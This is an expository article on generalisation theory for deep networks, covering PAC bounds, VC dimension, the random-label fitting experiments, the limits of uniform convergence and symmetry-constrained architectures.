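# Inductive biases, constrained model classes and performance guarantees in deep learning

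## What a guarantee about a learned model says

Machine learning is the construction of a function from examples. To build software that finds tumours in scans, for instance, a team runs a training procedure on scans that doctors have already labelled. The result is a function from scans to labels, which the team then applies to scans nobody has labelled. Generalisation theory, a branch of statistics and computer science, is the study of how well such a function will do on new examples and how much of this can be proved. For simple models, the theory has given usable error bounds for decades. The classical theorems also hold for deep neural networks, which are functions built from many layers of adjustable weights, but the resulting bounds are usually too large to be informative.

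Almost all of this work assumes that every example, old or new, is an independent draw from one unknown probability distribution over pairs of an input and its correct output. A loss function scores each prediction. For classification, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. The *hypothesis class* is the set of functions that a learning method can output. For a neural network, it contains every function that some setting of the weights produces. A function's *training error* is its average loss on the training examples, and its *true error* is its expected loss on a new draw from the same distribution. Only the training error can be computed, because the distribution is unknown.

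The *generalisation gap* is true error minus training error. A *generalisation bound* is an upper limit on true error that holds with a stated probability over the draw of the training data. A bound is *tight* if it is close to the true error, and *vacuous* if it is no lower than the error of random guessing.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, points out that the only unverifiable assumption in this setting is that examples are drawn independently from the distribution, and that everything else depends on it. In his example of predicting rain, the assumption fails for consecutive days, because today's weather depends on yesterday's, and is reasonable only for days well apart. The assumption also fails for the tumour software if the hospital buys a new scanner, because the new scans come from a different distribution. A bound proved for the old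 scans does not carry over to them.

### Probably approximately correct

The classical form of a guarantee goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), in which Valiant sought to define precisely which concepts a machine could learn from examples in a reasonable number of steps. His framework was later named "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. "Approximately" means that the learned function may be wrong on a fraction ε of new examples, called the error tolerance. "Probably" means that there is a failure probability δ that the training sample is so unrepresentative that the function exceeds this tolerance. Valiant's original condition used one parameter for both. According to a 2018 commentary, also titled *A theory of the learnable*, the learner had to succeed with probability at least 1 − 1/h, and its output could miss at most a 1/h share of the cases it should accept.

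The classical guarantees are probabilistic, because any finite sample might contain only the easy cases. PAC learning requires success under every distribution, but only when the training examples and the new examples come from the same one.

### One function and fresh data

The easiest case is a single function that somebody fixed before drawing the data. On each example it is either right or wrong, and the chance of wrong equals its true error. Its measured error on N examples therefore behaves like the share of heads in N flips of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such an average strays from its expected value:

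P( |measured error − true error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nε²)

If only an upper limit on true error matters, the leading 2 disappears. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2N )

This is the *test-set bound*. With 10,000 fresh labelled examples and 95% confidence, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. (A two-sided interval needs a slightly larger term, about 1.4 points either way.) The term doesn't depend on the model, so it is the same for a straight line and a network with a trillion weights. This bound is the baseline against which every other guarantee about error should be judged.

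Confidence is easier to improve here than precision. Cutting the failure probability from one in twenty to one in a million only widens the margin from 1.2 points to 2.6. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples, because the error of the estimate shrinks as 1/√N. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, estimates that a standard deviation of one percentage point requires roughly 2,500 examples.

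Langford recommends the exact binomial calculation over the square-root formula. For a classifier that makes 38 mistakes on 100 examples, the formula gives a 90% interval from 0.26 to 0.50, while the exact calculation gives 0.30 to 0.47. The difference grows as errors become rarer. If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 examples, the exact calculation puts its true error below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. The common shortcut of taking two standard deviations either side of the measured rate fails when errors are rare, because it gives an interval of zero width whenever the test shows no errors.

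The guarantee holds only if whoever trains the model commits to it before seeing the test examples. Comparing several models on one test set weakens the guarantee. *Formal guarantees in machine learning, statistics, and optimization* (Bach, 2022) gives a correction for T models that were all fixed beforehand, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(T/δ). With a thousand models and the same 10,000 examples, the margin for each model is then 2.2 points. The correction does not cover adjusting a model after looking at its test score.

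*Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) uses validation data, meaning labelled examples held back from fitting, to give numerically tight guarantees for deep networks in general. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan grants that such a bound predicts about as well as any bound could, but gives two reasons to want a different kind. The first is that labelled data cost money, and a developer would rather train on them. The second is that the bound explains nothing, since it amounts to saying that a model does well on unseen data because it did well on unseen data. Nagarajan thinks an explanation should use no more information than the learner had.

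### A function chosen from the training data

The same formula is not valid for the training set. As Nagarajan explains, each function has a small collection of misleading datasets, on which its measured error is far from its true error. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of drawing one of these datasets but doesn't identify them. Because training chooses the function based on the dataset, every training set could be misleading for the function it produces. For example, a lookup table that stores the training labels and answers "no tumour" to all other inputs has zero training error on every dataset with consistent labels, whatever its true error.

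The fix is to require training error to be close to true error for every function in the class at once, a condition called *uniform convergence*. The two errors are then close for whichever function training selects.

For a finite class the proof takes two lines, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out in full. By Hoeffding's inequality, each function has a chance of at most 2 · exp(−2Nε²) of having a gap of ε or more, in either direction. The chance that at least one of the |H| functions in the class does so is no larger than the sum of their separate chances (the "union bound"), which is 2|H| · exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving again, with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class satisfies

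true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N )

Apart from a factor of 2, this bound differs from the test-set bound only in including the logarithm of the number of functions, which adds little when the class is small. With 60,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the penalty is 0.9 percentage points for a choice among a thousand functions and 1.2 for a choice among a million.

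A network with a million weights is very small by current standards. If each weight is stored as a 32-bit number, one setting of the weights takes 32 million bits to write down, so the class contains up to 2 to the power 32,000,000 functions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. Dividing by 2N = 120,000 gives 185, and the square root is 13.6. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound with a penalty of 13.6 excludes no possible error rate. The penalty would fall to 1 only at about 11 million examples, and to five percentage points at about 4.4 billion.

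A sharper version exists for functions with no training errors. A function with true error above ε gets through N independent examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is below exp(−εN), and the union bound then gives

true error ≤ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / N

This is excellent for a class of a million functions and 60,000 examples, at about 0.03 points, but for the million-weight network it comes to 370, which is worse than before.

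The bound is loose partly because the proof counts two networks as separate risks even when they differ only in the last bit of one weight and label nearly every input identically. The larger problem is that the count includes every function the network could represent, and training does not choose among them at random.

### Hard constraints and soft biases

A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever determines which function it outputs when many fit the training data equally well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes two forms. A *hard constraint* removes functions from the hypothesis class, while a *soft bias* keeps every function available but makes the learner favor some over others.

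Curve fitting illustrates both hard and soft constraints. Allowing only polynomials of degree two is a hard constraint, so no amount of data will produce a cubic. The soft alternative is to allow degree fifteen and add to the training loss a penalty of the form Σ γʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient on xʲ and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient on x¹⁰ adds 1,024 times as much to the penalty as a constant term of the same size. If the points lie on a line, the fit comes out close to a line, because the higher terms would increase the penalty without improving the fit, but those terms remain available for data that follow a more complicated curve.

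The same choice arises in network design. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, is a fully connected network with most connections deleted and the remaining weights forced to repeat across the image. Wilson describes a soft version that keeps all the connections but penalises the weights a convolutional network would lack and differences between the weights it would share.

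Wilson argues that hard constraints are unnecessary and even undesirable, because real data may follow a rule only approximately. In his demonstration, a penalised degree-15 polynomial did as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial on three regression problems, at every training set size. This toy example shows how a penalty can replace a hard constraint, but it is one-dimensional and the right preference was easy to guess, so it doesn't establish what large networks need.

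However, only hard constraints tighten the finite-class bound. Suppose the sign of the polynomial serves as a yes-or-no classifier, with 32-bit coefficients and 10,000 training examples. At 95% confidence, the penalty is 5.9 percentage points for the quadratic, which has three coefficients, and 13.4 points for the polynomial of degree fifteen, which has sixteen. Adding the preference for low degrees leaves the larger penalty unchanged, however strong the preference, because the class still contains the same functions. To account for a soft bias, a bound must weight functions instead of counting them, and PAC-Bayes bounds are the best-known family of that kind.

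Some bias is unavoidable. By the no-free-lunch theorem, due to David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the 1990s, every learner scores exactly 50% on unseen examples, averaged over all possible yes-or-no labellings (summarised in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2023). *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal that have three two-valued features, so there are eight possible bowls. After six have been tasted, there are four ways to label the last two, and any guess is wrong half the time on average across those four.

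Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the popular conclusion that all learners are equally good. Averaging evenly over all labellings amounts to assuming that past examples carry no information about new ones, and nobody has justified that assumption. Their criticism does not refute the weaker claim that every rule that goes from data alone to a conclusion fails on some problem where another rule succeeds. Performance depends on how well the learner matches the problem. Wolpert's later *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses performance as an inner product, in effect a measure of overlap, between two vectors indexed by all possible target functions.

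### Four kinds of guarantee

Researchers use the word "guarantee" for several different things, and it is easy to take one for another.

The finite-class bound is a *bound computed before training*. Its penalty depends on the size of the class, the number of examples and the chosen confidence, which are all known in advance. The bound applies to every model in the class, including the deployed one, so it cannot reflect anything that went well in training.

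A *certificate* is a guarantee computed for one trained model. The test-set bound is the simplest. Other certificates use only the training data and depend on a measurable property of the trained model, such as how few bits it takes to store. Bach judges that guarantees computed from training data are non-trivial if there are enough data and the model class is well chosen. A certificate may cover a compressed or randomised version of the network that people actually use, so it is worth checking which model it applies to.

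A *learning rate* describes how fast a training method's excess error, meaning its true error minus the lowest error any function could achieve, falls as data accumulate. Guaranteeing a rate requires assumptions about the target, the function the method is trying to learn. Bach cites a stricter relative of the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that for any learning method and any rate of improvement, however slow, there is a distribution on which the method does worse than that rate. Mild assumptions do not help much. A Lipschitz target is one whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. For such a target with d input coordinates, the worst-case excess error shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+2)) with n examples. At that rate, halving the error takes 64 times as much data when d is 10, and about two quadrillion times as much when d is 100.

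Stronger assumptions improve the rate. If the 100-coordinate inputs lie on a 10-dimensional surface, the factor is 64 again. If the target has bounded derivatives up to order s, then d/s replaces d in the exponent. Bach notes that one can estimate the dimension of the inputs from the data, but not the smoothness of the target. A theorem that assumes smoothness may therefore be correct even though nobody can tell whether it applies to the problem at hand.

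The remaining kind of guarantee is a *property that holds for every input*. For example, a lender might build a credit model whose score can never fall when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same. This guarantee doesn't depend on probability or on the distribution of applicants, so it still holds when the applicants change. But it doesn't limit the error rate, so the model can satisfy it and still be wrong about most people.

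### What convex models offered

For linear models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, theorists could prove guarantees that cover both training and performance. The training loss has no local minima other than global ones, so gradient methods provably approach the best fit, and Bach's slides give the number of steps they need. Suppose uniform convergence also holds, so that every function's training loss is within ε of its true loss. The learned function's true loss is then at most its training loss plus ε. If the optimiser finds the minimum, that training loss is no higher than the training loss of the best function in the class, which is at most that function's true loss plus ε. The learned function's true loss is therefore within 2ε of the best in the class, plus any small error left by the optimiser. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues,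 2026) describes these as clean end-to-end guarantees for simple learning systems.

The best model in a class may still be poor. Zachary Lipton's *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* (KDnuggets, 2015) gives the example of a spell-checker, which can come with firm guarantees about the misspellings it catches but cannot replace a human editor. Lipton adds, admitting that the remark is cynical, that one can improve a guarantee either by improving the algorithm or by weakening the class it is compared with.

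Deep networks lack both halves of the proof. Their training loss is not convex, and Bach lists no guarantee that training succeeds in polynomial time. Simon and colleagues observe that networks both optimise and generalise better than the classical approaches can guarantee, and they favour a theory that aims for accurate average-case predictions rather than worst-case bounds. The missing optimisation theorem matters less for a model that already exists, because anyone can run the network on its training set and measure the training error. Bounding the gap between training and test error still requires a proof, and that proof cannot rely on the size of the hypothesis class, because ordinary networks can fit even randomly assigned labels.

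## Why the size of the hypothesis class stopped giving useful bounds

The ability of ordinary networks to fit random labels is the main evidence for a pessimistic argument about guarantees in deep learning. It runs as follows:

1. A guarantee computed from training data requires a hypothesis class of limited capacity, meaning one whose functions cannot match every possible labelling of the training inputs.
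2. The class of a large network has almost no such limit at the size of ordinary training sets.
3. So no guarantee for a large network follows from its training data.

The claim about networks has held up well in experiments. The claim about guarantees is true of only some kinds of guarantee, so the conclusion needs more care than it usually gets.

### Two measures of capacity

The finite-class bound depends on the number of functions in the class, so it doesn't help when the weights are real numbers and the class is infinite. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways the functions in a class can label a finite set of inputs. A class *shatters* a set of m inputs if its functions produce all 2ᵐ possible patterns of yes-or-no labels on that set. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter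 three points that form a triangle but no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

A class of VC dimension d needs roughly d/ε² examples before training error comes within ε of true error for every function in it. With n examples, the bound on the gap between the two errors is therefore √(d/n), up to a constant factor.

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that a ReLU network with W weights in L layers has a VC dimension of at most a constant times W · L · log W. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For realistic depths, nobody can improve this bound by more than a constant factor, because Bartlett and colleagues also built networks that reach it. These networks store long strings of labels in the binary digits of individual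 weights. The input determines which weight to select, and later layers extract the right digit. Nobody trains networks like that, and the VC dimension of a particular architecture may be well below this bound.

ResNet-18, a common image network, has 18 layers and about 11.2 million weights when it sorts images into ten classes. With the constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the formula gives a VC dimension of about 4.7 billion. The penalty for 50,000 training images is then about 307, and any penalty above 1 makes the bound useless. Reducing the penalty to 0.05 would take about 1.9 trillion images. Storing each weight in 32 bits caps the VC dimension at 358 million, because a class of 2ᵏ functions cannot shatter more than k points, but this only lowers the penalty to 85.

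*Rademacher complexity* is a finer measure, because it depends on the actual training inputs and not on the worst possible ones. Give each input xᵢ a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by flipping a fair coin, and find the function h in the class H that agrees best with the coin flips. The average over all coin flips is

R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

A single fixed function scores 0 because on average it agrees with half the flips. A class that can match every labelling scores 1. The standard bound for yes-or-no classifiers adds this score and a small confidence term to the training error, so a score of 1 makes the bound vacuous.

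A network with a VC dimension in the billions could still have small Rademacher complexity on photographs, because the inputs it can shatter might look nothing like photographs. One way to test this is to give real images random labels and see whether training can fit them.

### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran this test on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 training images in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one and retrained standard networks with the same optimiser and settings. Since the new labels were unrelated to the images, test accuracy could only be about 10%. The table gives their results without explicit regularisation (the usual additions to training that discourage overfitting).

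| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

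All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The larger Inception V3 network memorised 95.2% of its random labels but classified 0.11% of the test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Convolutional networks also fitted inputs of pure random noise, so their architecture did not prevent memorisation. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The same network can evidently learn whatever pattern remains in the data and memorise the random labels.

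Regularisation made less difference than theory had suggested. On CIFAR-10, random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where test accuracy was 59.8% with no regularisation, 72.95% with altered copies of the training images, and 77.84% after adding weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training). Even with weight decay and dropout, Inception V3 memorised 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. The one exception was AlexNet, which failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay, so there a regulariser did restrict what training could fit.

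The consequence for bounds is simple. Consider any bound whose penalty depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the training procedure. All of these were the same for true and random labels, so the penalty is the same too. With random labels, training error was zero and true error 90%, so a valid penalty must be at least 0.9. It is then at least 0.9 for the network with true labels as well, although that network's gap was only about 14 points. Zhang and colleagues point out that this also disposes of *uniform stability*, a measure of how much one replaced example can change the output of training in the worst case, because it does not depend on the labels. (Wilson's view is that soft biases dissolve the puzzle, but a bound has to take account of them explicitly.)

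Even very small networks can fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 103,072 weights. To construct the network, one can project the inputs onto a line where no two coincide and give each hidden unit a threshold just below one of the projected points. The lowest point activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on. One can then choose the output weights in order, so that each fits the label of one more point without changing the outputs for the points below it.

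Models other than deep networks can also fit their training data perfectly and still generalise well. Zhang and colleagues exactly fitted the training labels of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by solving one linear system with as many unknowns as training examples. The test error was 1.2%, and adding regularisation did not reduce it.

### Keeping only the functions that training returns

These experiments support the claim that large networks have almost no limit on capacity, but they don't show that every guarantee needs such a limit. Limited VC dimension is necessary for PAC learning, but PAC learning requires success under every distribution, including those in which photographs have random labels. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) states that uniform convergence may be necessary for a problem to be learnable in this sense and still fail to explain why a particular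 algorithm does well on a particular distribution.

One possible fix is to discard the functions that training never produces on realistic data and apply uniform convergence to the rest. Many bounds published after 2016 attempt this, typically by limiting the size of the weights. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) presents a case in which uniform convergence gives no useful bound even when applied only to the functions that training does produce.

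Their example is a linear classifier trained on m examples. Each input has a few signal coordinates and a very large number D of noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part of the input is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise part is Gaussian and independent of the label, with a squared length of about 32. Training starts from zero weights and adds y times the input for every example. The final signal weights are therefore 2mu, and the final noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

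Multiplying the classifier's output by the correct label gives a score that is positive when the answer is right. With m = 1,000 training examples and D = 1,000,000 noise coordinates, the signal in a new input contributes 2mu · 2u = 4 to this score. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32 · √(m/D), which is about 1, so the classifier mislabels only about 4 new inputs in 100,000. On a training example, the noise matches its own copy in the weights and adds about 32, for a score near 36. Reversing the sign of that noise, with the signal and label unchanged, makes the score about 4 − 32 = −28. The classifier therefore gets every noise-reversed training example wrong, even though it gets nearly every new input right.

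This defeats uniform convergence because Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform-convergence bound may exclude a share δ of all possible datasets, by probability, but it must exclude the same ones for every function. If δ is at most 1/4, at least half of all datasets, by probability, are retained along with their reversed versions. Among these, take a dataset S whose trained classifier behaves typically, with true error at most some tiny ε and measured error 1 on the reversed dataset. The bound must cover this difference, so it is at least 1 − ε. Restricting the class further cannot help, since it already contains only functions that the algorithm returns on the retained datasets, and all of them can have true error below ε.

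In this example, measured error is far above true error, which is harmless. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a bound that only limits how far true error can exceed training error, as Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge. They replied in 2019 that existing techniques control the gap in both directions, and they showed that PAC-Bayes bounds, although usually one-sided in form, are also nearly vacuous in their settings. One-sided bounds in the useful direction do exist for some simple models. Koehler, Sur and colleagues proved that, for linear predictors on Gaussian inputs, Rademacher complexity and training error together can control test error. Their theorem recovers an earlier bound for linear regression that is tight even when the model fits the training data exactly.

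Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. They placed 1,000-dimensional inputs on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, with a different label for each sphere, and trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, test error fell roughly as 1/√m. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, although the new dataset was as probable as the original. The evidence about the network is empirical, since nobody has a formula for the weights that training found. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny distortions around the training points. They note that their result does not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight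 decay, which many practical systems use.

In the linear example, setting all the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with few parameters, low error and a good bound. But that bound applies to the modified classifier, and uniform convergence cannot extend it to the original one.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that other arguments can carry it back. They compare the trained model with a surrogate, a predictor that resembles it but fits the training data less closely. The expected generalisation gap of the model is then exactly the sum of three expected differences:

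- the true error of the model minus the true error of the surrogate,
- the true error of the surrogate minus its training error,
- the training error of the surrogate minus the training error of the model.

Uniform convergence has to hold only for the surrogates, where it bounds the difference between their true and training errors. Separate calculations handle the remaining terms.

Negrea and colleagues apply this to linear regression with more coefficients than examples and noisy outputs, where the learner picks the smallest coefficient vector that fits the data exactly. Under suitable conditions on the inputs, the true error of this fit approaches the variance of the noise, which is the best possible. Its training error is zero, so the gap between the two errors also approaches the noise variance. Yet for any class that contains the learned vector with probability above 2/3, the uniform-convergence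 bound never settles at or below 1.5 times that variance, however much data there is. Their surrogate is the smallest vector that fits the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Its training error on the noisy labels is the average squared noise. If the inputs have very many directions of low variance, the fitted noise spreads thinly across them and hardly changes predictions on new inputs. Uniform convergence does hold for surrogates of this kind. In a second example, modelled on one by Nagarajan and Kolter, discarding a few bits of information about the training set was enough to give a suitable surrogate.

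The reply shows that uniform convergence can still serve as one step in an explanation. A developer cannot use it to calculate a numerical bound, however, because computing the noise-free surrogate would require labels without noise.

### Limits on any estimate from training data

Uniform convergence is only one way to prove generalization bounds, so its failure does not rule out the others. Jiang and colleagues compared more than a dozen bounds of many kinds on trained networks and found none that was tight on all of them. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked whether any bound could be, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*.

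A hypothesis class is *estimable* with accuracy ε if some rule takes the learned function and the training set and, with high probability, returns a number within ε of the true error. The rule must work for every learning algorithm and for every distribution that some function in the class labels perfectly. A bound that was tight for all these algorithms and distributions would be such a rule, so a class that is not estimable has no universally tight bound.

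Their theorem concerns a class of VC dimension d and at most d/2 training examples. In this setting, every rule that estimates true error from the learned function and the training data is off by about 1/8 or more for many combinations of algorithm and distribution. To see why, take d inputs that the class shatters, choose their true labels at random, and draw n examples. Suppose the learner returns a function h that fits all of them. In one case, the learner always returns h when h fits, and h happens to be the truth, so the true error is zero. In the other, the learner picked h arbitrarily from all the functions that fit, so h is wrong on about half of the inputs outside the training set and its true error is about (d − n)/2d or more. The rule receives the same function and data in both cases, so it gives the same estimate. That estimate must be off by at least (d − n)/4d in one of them,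 which is 1/8 when n = d/2 and approaches 1/4 when n is much smaller than d.

Gastpar and colleagues put the share of combinations on which estimation fails at 49% or more. That figure weights all labellings evenly, so it does not mean that estimates fail on half of real problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald raised the same objection to popular readings of the no-free-lunch theorem. Gastpar and colleagues illustrate their theorem with an ordinary image dataset, half of it used for training, and conclude that no rule can beat a random guess without some assumption about how the images relate to their labels. Some such assumption is surely true of real photographs, and the theorem shows that a tight bound has to rely on one.

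A rule for estimating error might do better if it also used a full description of the learning algorithm. This makes the task easy for some algorithms. If an algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same function, its training error estimates its true error as well as a test error would. But Gastpar and colleagues proved that no error estimate can be tight on every distribution for an algorithm that learns a sufficiently rich family of functions.

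Parity functions show how this happens. A parity function computes whether a fixed subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose an algorithm is biased toward a certain subfamily of parities and returns a member of it whenever one fits the data. If there are fewer examples than input bits, a parity outside the subfamily will often produce data that some member also fits. The learned function then has a true error of either 0 or 1/2, and the data and the algorithm's description are not enough to tell which. The safest estimate is 1/4, which is always off by 1/4. Gastpar and colleagues proved that for any such algorithm, every estimate can be off by at least 1/4 with probability above 0.14. For deterministic algorithms with at least six examples, that probability rises above 0.32. In an analogous problem with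 11 labels, the estimate is off by about 0.45 with probability above 0.4.

The result applies to some neural networks, since networks can represent parities and some specially designed ones can learn a suitable subfamily by gradient descent. But parities are an extreme case, because two that agree on a small training set may agree on other inputs no more often than chance. By contrast, two image classifiers that agree on 50,000 photographs usually agree on most others.

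Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, narrowed the question to the average over a given family of distributions. One theorem covers algorithms that return a function from some favoured set whenever one fits the data. For a class of large VC dimension d and at most √d/10 examples, there is a favoured set and a family of distributions for which every estimate is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. If ResNet-18 has a VC dimension of 4.7 billion, the theorem applies to training sets of up to about 6,900 images, well short of 50,000. They list the case of between √d and d examples as an open question.

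The positive results matter more in practice. If removing several training examples hardly changes an algorithm's loss, then a tight bound exists for it. This is plausible because one could train without those examples and measure the error on them, and the full model's error should be close to that. A tight estimate also exists for every algorithm if some learner is accurate on the family of distributions, because one can estimate a model's error by comparing its predictions with that learner's. More generally, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* relates the existence of tight bounds to the conditional variance of the loss, which is roughly how much the true error can still vary once the training data are known.

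Stability does not explain every success either. In *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, Katende (2026) derives a generalization bound from how strongly a training run damps the effect of replacing one example, and shows that this bound cannot be small for some interpolating methods with low true error. One such case is again linear regression with more coefficients than training examples, where replacing one example can shift predictions substantially in directions that contribute almost nothing to average error. Katende measures stability by the change in predictions at the worst input, which is a stricter criterion than stability of the loss.

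### Which published bounds the theorems cover

*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) classifies bounds by what their penalty depends on. A uniform bound, such as a VC bound, has the same penalty for every function in the class. A non-uniform bound has a penalty that varies with the learned function, and an algorithm-dependent bound has one that also varies with the training method. The 1/8 theorem concerns uniform and non-uniform bounds, and the trade-off between learning and estimation concerns algorithm-dependent ones.

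It is harder to say which published bounds the 1/8 theorem covers. In the 2023 paper, Gastpar and colleagues argue that it covers VC and Rademacher bounds, bounds based on various weight norms, some PAC-Bayes bounds and some bounds based on compressing the network. They call this view expansive and set out objections to it. A critic might say that practical networks do not meet their definition of overparameterisation, under which no algorithm can learn all the distributions in question. A critic might also deny that a given bound is independent of the algorithm or the distribution, or argue that a bound need not be tight everywhere, because anyone who applies it to a trained model can see whether the result is useful.

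The last objection is the strongest. The theorem implies that a valid bound must be loose for some combinations of algorithm and distribution, but it does not imply that the bound is loose for the particular network being evaluated. A certificate that a network's true error is below 5% is just as useful if the same formula gives 60% for other networks. For example, the penalty in a PAC-Bayes bound depends on a preference among functions fixed before seeing the data, so the bound is loose by design when the learned function ranks low in that preference. The theorem rules out a formula that is tight for every preference at once.

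Based on their results, Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised models state either the distributions for which it is tight or an assumption about the algorithm that excludes the bad cases. *PAC-Chernoff Bounds* (2023) takes the first approach. For a finite class, it derives a bound whose penalty depends on the data distribution and which is tight for any algorithm that fits the training set, even if the class is overparameterised. Because the distribution is unknown in practice, the bound is better suited to explaining why some interpolating models do well than to certifying one of them.

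The pessimistic argument therefore holds for guarantees that must be tight for every dataset. There can still be guarantees that are always valid but tight only when the data or the algorithm is favorable.

### Predictions in place of bounds

Simon and colleagues favour average-case predictions over worst-case bounds, and call their project "learning mechanics" by analogy with the branches of physics. One of their arguments is that networks are easy to measure, since a researcher can record every weight and loss value in a training run and check a prediction against them. They also point to existing successes, including simplified networks whose training has an exact mathematical description, and scaling laws, empirical formulas that relate a model's test loss to quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. Developers already use scaling laws to decide how to allocate computing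 resources. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, presumably including networks built to learn parities, and they accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic networks.

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) takes a similar approach. It follows the network's outputs during training and separates the directions in which training reduces the loss from those in which it does not. Error that remains in the second set of directions has no effect on any test prediction, which would explain how a network can absorb noise without harm. For squared loss, the paper proves that the change in the test outputs is a fixed linear function of the change in the training outputs over the same run. In its experiment, the predicted changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the real ones and a relative error of 16.5%. That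 is a good result for a prediction, but an estimate that could be 16.5% too low cannot serve as an upper bound on error.

Researchers can use predictions of this kind, instead of bounds that never gave useful numbers, to explain why large networks generalise or to choose a model's size before an expensive training run. The predictions are no substitute for a guarantee about a particular model, because they have no stated probability of failure and a user may be unable to tell when a new network or dataset falls outside the conditions in which researchers checked them.

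## Building symmetry and locality into the architecture

A tight bound must assume something about the data. Network designers have long built models that assume moving, rotating or reordering the input changes the correct answer in a known way. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat if the cat is shifted ten pixels to the left. Theorists can prove that building in such a constraint reduces the number of training examples needed, sometimes greatly. They have had much less success using it to prove guarantees about a trained network.

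### From a fully connected layer to a convolution

A fully connected layer that maps a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels to another image of the same size has a separate weight for each pair of input and output pixels. With 1,024 pixels in each image, that makes 1,048,576 weights. If each output pixel depends only on the 3 by 3 patch of input around it, a restriction called *locality*, the layer is locally connected and has nine weights per output pixel, or 9,216 in total. If all output pixels must also use the same nine weights, a restriction called *weight sharing*, the layer is a convolution and has nine weights in total.

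Weight sharing makes the layer *equivariant* to shifts, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. For example, suppose a layer replaces each number in a row by the average of itself and its left neighbour. It turns 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 2, 2, 0. If the 4 moves one place to the right, the output becomes 0, 0, 0, 2, 2. A function is *invariant* if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. Taking the maximum of the output row gives an invariant result, since it is 2 in both cases. In symbols, an equivariant function satisfies f(gx) = g·f(x) and an invariant one f(gx) = f(x), for every transformation g in a *group*. A group is a set of transformations, such as all rotations, that one can combine and undo.

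If the correct function has a symmetry, building that symmetry into the architecture removes only wrong functions from the hypothesis class. The learner then has fewer candidates to rule out, so it needs fewer examples.

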